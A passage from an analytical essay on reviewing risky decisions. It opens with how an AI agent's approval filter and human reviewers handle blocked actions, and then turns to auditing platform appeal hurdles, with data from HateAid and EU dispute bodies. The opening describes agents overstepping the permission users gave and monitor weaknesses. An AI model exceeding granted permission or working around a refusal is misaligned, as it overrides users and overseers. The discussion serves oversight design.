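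Auto mode partly does this. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent not to look for a way around the refusal, and it hands approvals back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Those limits may be reasonable for coding, where a false alarm usually means one retry, but 20 blocked attempts would be far too many for an agent that moves money.

Binding refusals also make the reviewer's mistakes last longer. If she wrongly refuses 5% of 40 requests a day, two safe actions are blocked each day, and if each mistake takes two hours to correct, the delays total four hours. A person should be able to reopen a request when the facts change, for example when the supplier sends the missing order number, but the agent should not.

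An approval should name the action and its target, and expire after use. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but interpreted the user's words as giving more permission than they did. A request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history, and permission for one deletion doesn't cover the next.

The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the agent. For a payment, software can show the amount and the destination account next to the account number already on file. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The filter did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager behaviour when it also saw these. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.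 Human reviewers may react differently from software, but these results support showing them the original request next to the exact action.

Raw records take longer to read than a summary. Two extra minutes on each of 40 daily requests would add 80 minutes of work. OWASP recommends AI-written explanations to speed up reviews. A program separate from the agent could write them from the logged action and link to the original record. Some safe actions will still look suspicious without the agent's own explanation, and the reviewer will have to ask the user about them.

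When the queue is full, the safest response is to stop accepting requests and approve nothing by default. If the company pauses its agents at 20 open requests and the reviewer decides ten an hour, the last request waits two hours, and ten idle agents would lose a total of 20 hours of working time. An outsider who controls one agent could cause this on purpose, so the software should first pause any agent that is sending an unusual number of requests. Pausing an agent in the middle of a task can also be dangerous. An agent about to move a customer database should get approval for the whole job before it starts, because stopping halfway could leave customers with no working system.

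## Measuring what the defences cost people with good appeals

An operator who pauses an agent can see from its logs what was lost. The effect of hurdles on people is harder to audit, because someone who opens an appeal form and closes it again leaves at most a line in a server log, and someone who never opens the form because they have heard that appealing is pointless leaves no record.

### Why a higher reversal rate proves little

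Suppose users file 5,000 appeals a month, 1,000 of them good, and reviewers make no mistakes. The operator then adds an identity check, and the reversal rate doubles. Two very different things could have happened:

| | Before | After, if mostly bad appeals disappear | After, if many good ones disappear too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good appeals | 1,000 | 950 | 400 |
| Bad appeals | 4,000 | 1,425 | 600 |
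| Reversal rate | 20% | 40% | 40% |

We could tell the two apart by the number of reversals if nothing else changed. But if engineers fix a faulty classifier in the same month, good appeals fall because fewer people have been wronged. Similarly, everyone started seeing the CFPB's new warnings on the same day, so complaint totals can't show how many honest people the warnings deterred.

### An audit in five steps

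1. **Count every stage.** For each 1,000 decisions, record how many people start an appeal, how many finish it and how many win. Include people who are locked out of appealing, or they will vanish from the figures.
2. **Exempt a random share of people from the hurdle.** Everyone else goes through it as before, so the test makes nobody's appeal harder. Software should draw the lots before people learn about the hurdle, and should keep linked accounts together. Otherwise a spammer can open accounts until one is exempt.
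3. **Compare good appeals granted per 1,000 decisions.** Reviewers shouldn't know who is exempt. A second team should recheck a sample of the granted appeals in both groups, because the exempt group may also contain more successful forgeries.
4. **Review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.** The exemption shows only what one hurdle costs. Some wronged people won't appeal even without it.
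5. **Break the results down** by language, disability, income and type of user.

The comparison in step 3 shows how many people the hurdle deters but not how much waiting it saves, because if the hurdle shortens the queue, exempt people get faster answers too. To measure the waiting saved, the operator could switch the hurdle on and off for whole weeks, in random order.

Meta could run a test like this when it adds the text box and file upload it promised the European Commission. If it gave them to a random half of its EU users a few weeks early, it could see how many good appeals had been failing for lack of an explanation. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough for people whose accounts Meta has wrongly suspended. The article quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700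 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and how much of the checking will be automated.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose 11% of exempt people who click "appeal" end up winning, and the operator wants to know if the hurdle cuts this to 9%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

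Here *p*₁ is 0.11 and *p*₂ is 0.09. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1798 / 0.0004, or about 3,500 people per group. AppealMod's trial had about 440. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

This works only if people meet the hurdle after they click. If the removal notice already mentions a fee, some people will never click, and the operator has to count from the original decision. In the first example, with a million removals, the longer form brought in 6,000 good appeals. If reviewers grant 80% of those, that is 4.8 successful appeals per 1,000 removals. Detecting the same proportional fall, to 3.93, takes about 90,000 removals in each group. A large platform makes that many quickly, but a small payment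 firm might need years and would learn more from phoning 50 people who abandoned the form.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

In the same example, users don't appeal 984,200 removals, and 14,000 of these (1.4%) are wrong. A random sample of 2,000 unappealed removals would contain about 28 mistakes, enough to estimate the total number of mistakes to within about 5,000.

But the reviewers would have to be very accurate. If they mistakenly object to 5% of correct removals, they will produce 99 false reports of mistakes. Requiring two reviewers to agree independently cuts the false reports to about five. But if each reviewer overlooks a fifth of real mistakes, the pair will find only 18 of the 28. The operator can plant cases with known answers to measure both error rates and correct its estimate.

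The files also lack the user's explanation, since nobody asked for it. A reviewer who sees the photograph of the scar without that explanation may make the same mistake as the classifier. The operator should write to people whose cases look doubtful, ask for the missing context, and ask why they didn't appeal. Someone who didn't know they could appeal needed a clearer notice, while someone who couldn't upload their passport was stopped by the defence itself.

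### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a tenth of appellants write in a second language, and a new form cuts their success rate from 11% to 5.5%. Everyone else's rate rises to 11.6% because the form prompts them for useful evidence. The overall rate stays at 11%, so an operator who looks only at that figure concludes that the form is harmless.

A loss that large is fairly easy to detect if someone looks for it. The test needs about 390 people from the affected group on each side, and an audit with 3,500 people per side would already include about 350. Detecting smaller losses requires a longer test or deliberate oversampling of the group. An operator that checks 20 groups should expect one to look different by chance, so it should name the groups it worries about in advance and repeat the test before acting on an unexpected difference.

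Operators know which language a person uses, but usually not their income or whether they have a disability. They shouldn't demand this information from appellants, but they can ask for it in a voluntary survey after the case closes, provided that reviewers never see the answers. A survey of appellants will miss people who never started an appeal, so operators should also send it to some of those people.

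The type of user matters too. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises tests by digiQ, a Slovak group that monitors online hate. When digiQ used the special reporting channels for expert organisations, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. When it reported as an ordinary user, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report, and TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. These were complaints rather than appeals, but here too an average across both types of user would have hidden the worse results for ordinary users.

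### Who gives up

Researchers who study public services call such hurdles administrative burdens. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Herd and Moynihan divide them into learning costs (finding out what to do), compliance costs (doing it) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. The time it takes to fill in a form clearly reflects only the compliance costs. A warning about false statements, for example, takes a few seconds to read but may cause hours of worry.

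*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) provides the best evidence that burdens can shut out the wrong people. It studied closures of US Social Security field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The share of applicants who succeeded therefore fell by about 7%, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The effects were largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

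Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the extra travel or the loss of information. This suggests that a slow, overloaded appeal channel may deter people even if its form is short.

Not every hurdle works this way. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for food assistance but hadn't claimed it. Over nine months, 6% of those who got no help enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and 18% of those who also got help applying. The extra people who enrolled were less needy on average than those who enrolled unaided. But they were still entitled to the money, and neediness isn't the right test for an appeal, since a wealthy seller with a good appeal deserves a reversal as much as a poor one does. In the Indonesian trial, a longer application deterred rich and poor about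 equally. Together, these results don't support any general rule about whom a hurdle will deter, so an operator has to test its own hurdles.

Studies of platform users are newer and weaker. In a 2025 user study by the German organisation das NETTZ, participants abandoned 27% of their reports of illegal content. Many said that the choices overwhelmed them or that they didn't know how to continue. *Recht ohne Reichweite*, a report by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, cites this study and adds other possible reasons. Reporting a threat on Facebook took five clicks as a breach of the platform's rules but at least 15 as a breach of the law. Some forms warned of penalties for false statements or advised users to consult a lawyer. TikTok allowed only 400 characters for an explanation, so the length limits that save reviewers time can also make reporting harder.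 Nobody checked how many of the abandoned reports were justified, and filing an appeal may be easier or harder than filing a report.

### HateAid's tests of internal appeals

To test what happens to people who don't give up, HateAid also reported 301 posts and comments that its lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal. It reported them to five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. When a platform refused to act, HateAid often appealed, 134 times in all. The success rate of these appeals fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

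| Platform | Appeals that succeeded, 2024 | Appeals that succeeded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 19% | 0% |
| X | 18% | 21% |

YouTube is missing because its appeal routes were barely accessible. It offered no internal appeal at all for comments that users had reported.

Facebook and Instagram became much faster at deciding appeals as they became less likely to grant them. In 2024 Facebook took more than a week to decide half of HateAid's appeals, but in 2025 it decided 94% within three days. An operator that tracked only speed would have recorded a big improvement. The change coincided with new Meta rules that tolerate more political and religious content, though HateAid points out that these rules shouldn't affect illegal content.

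HateAid says its results aren't representative. It chose the cases itself, they differed from year to year, and the figures for some platforms must rest on a handful of appeals. Its lawyers may also have misjudged some of the content. Still, these were well-argued appeals from experts, so a success rate near zero suggests that other people's appeals are unlikely to do better.

HateAid also suspects that software alone decided some appeals, which the Digital Services Act forbids. In 2024 TikTok answered 76% of its appeals after exactly 30 minutes. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because human reviewers' answers could show the same pattern if the platform sent them in batches.

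### Outside reviewers who never see the content

Decisions by independent dispute bodies are an imperfect outside check on platforms' accuracy, because some are made by default. Maynard calculates that 85.5% of these bodies' decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms (6,641 of 7,770). He suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms may judge their own work too kindly. Default decisions are probably a bigger reason. Appeals Centre Europe makes them in the user's favour if it doesn't receive the content within 30 days.

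According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, Appeals Centre Europe started accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but it could examine the content in fewer than 150.

Across all types of dispute, the centre made 7,378 default decisions. After seeing the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but 59% of those in which the centre had seen the content. For suspended accounts, they won only 35% of the cases the centre could examine. Even that isn't an error rate for suspensions, because platforms may find it easier, or more attractive, to send the content in cases they expect to win.

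Maynard's total doesn't separate out the default decisions. If outside bodies sided with users in 59% of the cases they could examine, defaults would have to make up about 65% of all decisions to produce his 85.5%. That share is plausible, because Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) states that the centre began issuing default decisions in August 2025, when its monthly total rose from 110 decisions to 818. In the first half of that year, before the change, outside bodies overturned only 52% of the decisions they reviewed.

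Other bodies face the same difficulty. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that the German body User Rights found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. But in disputes over restricted content, where User Rights expected the platform to send the material, it decided 66% of cases without full information, nearly always for the user. When it reviewed the legal substance, 72.1% of the platforms' assessments failed. Some of the writers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is worthwhile.

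Someone who wins by default may also gain nothing, because platforms don't have to follow the decisions. The outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. HateAid took 50 of its refused reports to outside bodies, and half of those disputes had no decision after at least 90 days. When a body did tell platforms to remove the content, they did so in about two-thirds of cases.

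Very few people take a refused appeal to an outside dispute. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in half a year, about one for every 1,800 appeals that platforms refused. The other people may have accepted the refusal, not known about the option, or given up. The totals don't show which, and the operator has the same problem with its own appeals.

### The platforms' side

YouTube says it withheld content to protect its users. In Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025), a spokesperson said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, and that YouTube needed a data-sharing agreement that complied with EU privacy law. The concern is reasonable because a suspended account can contain other people's private messages and photographs. The two sides have since resolved it by signing an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send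 content.

Privacy is a weaker explanation for missing content at Meta, which sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. In *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, the centre's chief executive told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations". Some say they can't find the content. Eder and colleagues agree that tracing a decision through a platform's internal systems can be difficult, but a platform that can't find the post behind a suspension can hardly review the suspension properly itself.

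Platforms also object to the cost. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) draw on experience with an industry working group to argue that outside review rewards quantity over quality, because users pay nothing and platforms pay regardless of who wins. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which outside review made a simulated platform's decisions more accurate. In that experiment, the decisions were binding and users paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won.

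The argument is plausible, but Sullivan and colleagues offer no data on how many weak disputes a fee would prevent, and they call for empirical research. Hungary may be a good place to start. Its dispute body charged users about €10 until March 2026 and now charges nothing, so researchers could compare the number and quality of disputes before and after the change. This comparison would have the weaknesses already described, but bodies in other countries that didn't change their fees could serve as a control.

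### Weighing a lost good appeal against a wrongful reversal

An operator can learn from an audit how many good appeals a hurdle stops and how many wrongful reversals it prevents. To decide whether the hurdle is worthwhile, the operator also has to compare the harm done by each kind of error. Let *R* be the harm from one wrongful reversal divided by the harm from one lost good appeal. If restoring a scammer's account does three times as much damage as leaving an honest user suspended, *R* is 3.

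Suppose 1,000 people have good cases and 4,000 have bad ones. Reviewers refuse 20% of good appeals and grant 5% of bad ones. A good appeal counts as lost if the person never files it or a reviewer refuses it.

| | No hurdle | Short form | Deposit and identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good appeals filed | 900 | 800 | 500 |
| Bad appeals filed | 2,400 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Good appeals lost | 280 | 360 | 600 |
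| Wrongful reversals | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| Total harm if *R* = 0.5 | **340** | 385 | 605 |
| Total harm if *R* = 3 | 640 | **510** | 630 |
| Total harm if *R* = 20 | 2,680 | 1,360 | **800** |

The total harm is the number of good appeals lost plus *R* times the number of wrongful reversals. It is lowest with no hurdle when *R* is below about 1.1, with the short form when *R* is between 1.1 and 6, and with the deposit and identity check when *R* is above 6.

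For photographs that might break a nudity rule, *R* is probably low, since restoring one by mistake does little damage. For a seller of chargers that catch fire, it could be far above 20. The operator needs only a rough idea of which range a type of case falls into, but it shouldn't choose that range alone. A payment firm, for example, will tend to set *R* too high because it bears its own fraud losses, while the customer bears the harm of a wrongly frozen balance.

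Limited capacity can change the answer. Suppose staff can read only 1,800 appeals, and unread ones fail. With no hurdle, people file 3,300, staff read a random 1,800, and 607 good appeals are lost. With the short form, people file exactly 1,800, staff read them all, and only 360 good appeals are lost. Wrongful reversals also fall from 65 to 50. A mild hurdle can make an overloaded channel serve honest people better, whatever the value of *R*, but the operator should remove it once there are enough reviewers.

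A high *R* is also a reason to check evidence more carefully, which may work better than discouraging people from appealing. If reviewers confirmed documents with their issuers and so wrongly granted only 1% of bad appeals, there would be 24 wrongful reversals with no hurdle, instead of 120. At *R* = 20, the total harm would be 760, slightly less than with the deposit and identity check, and 320 more people would win good appeals. The operator would have to pay for 3,300 careful reviews instead of 700 ordinary ones.
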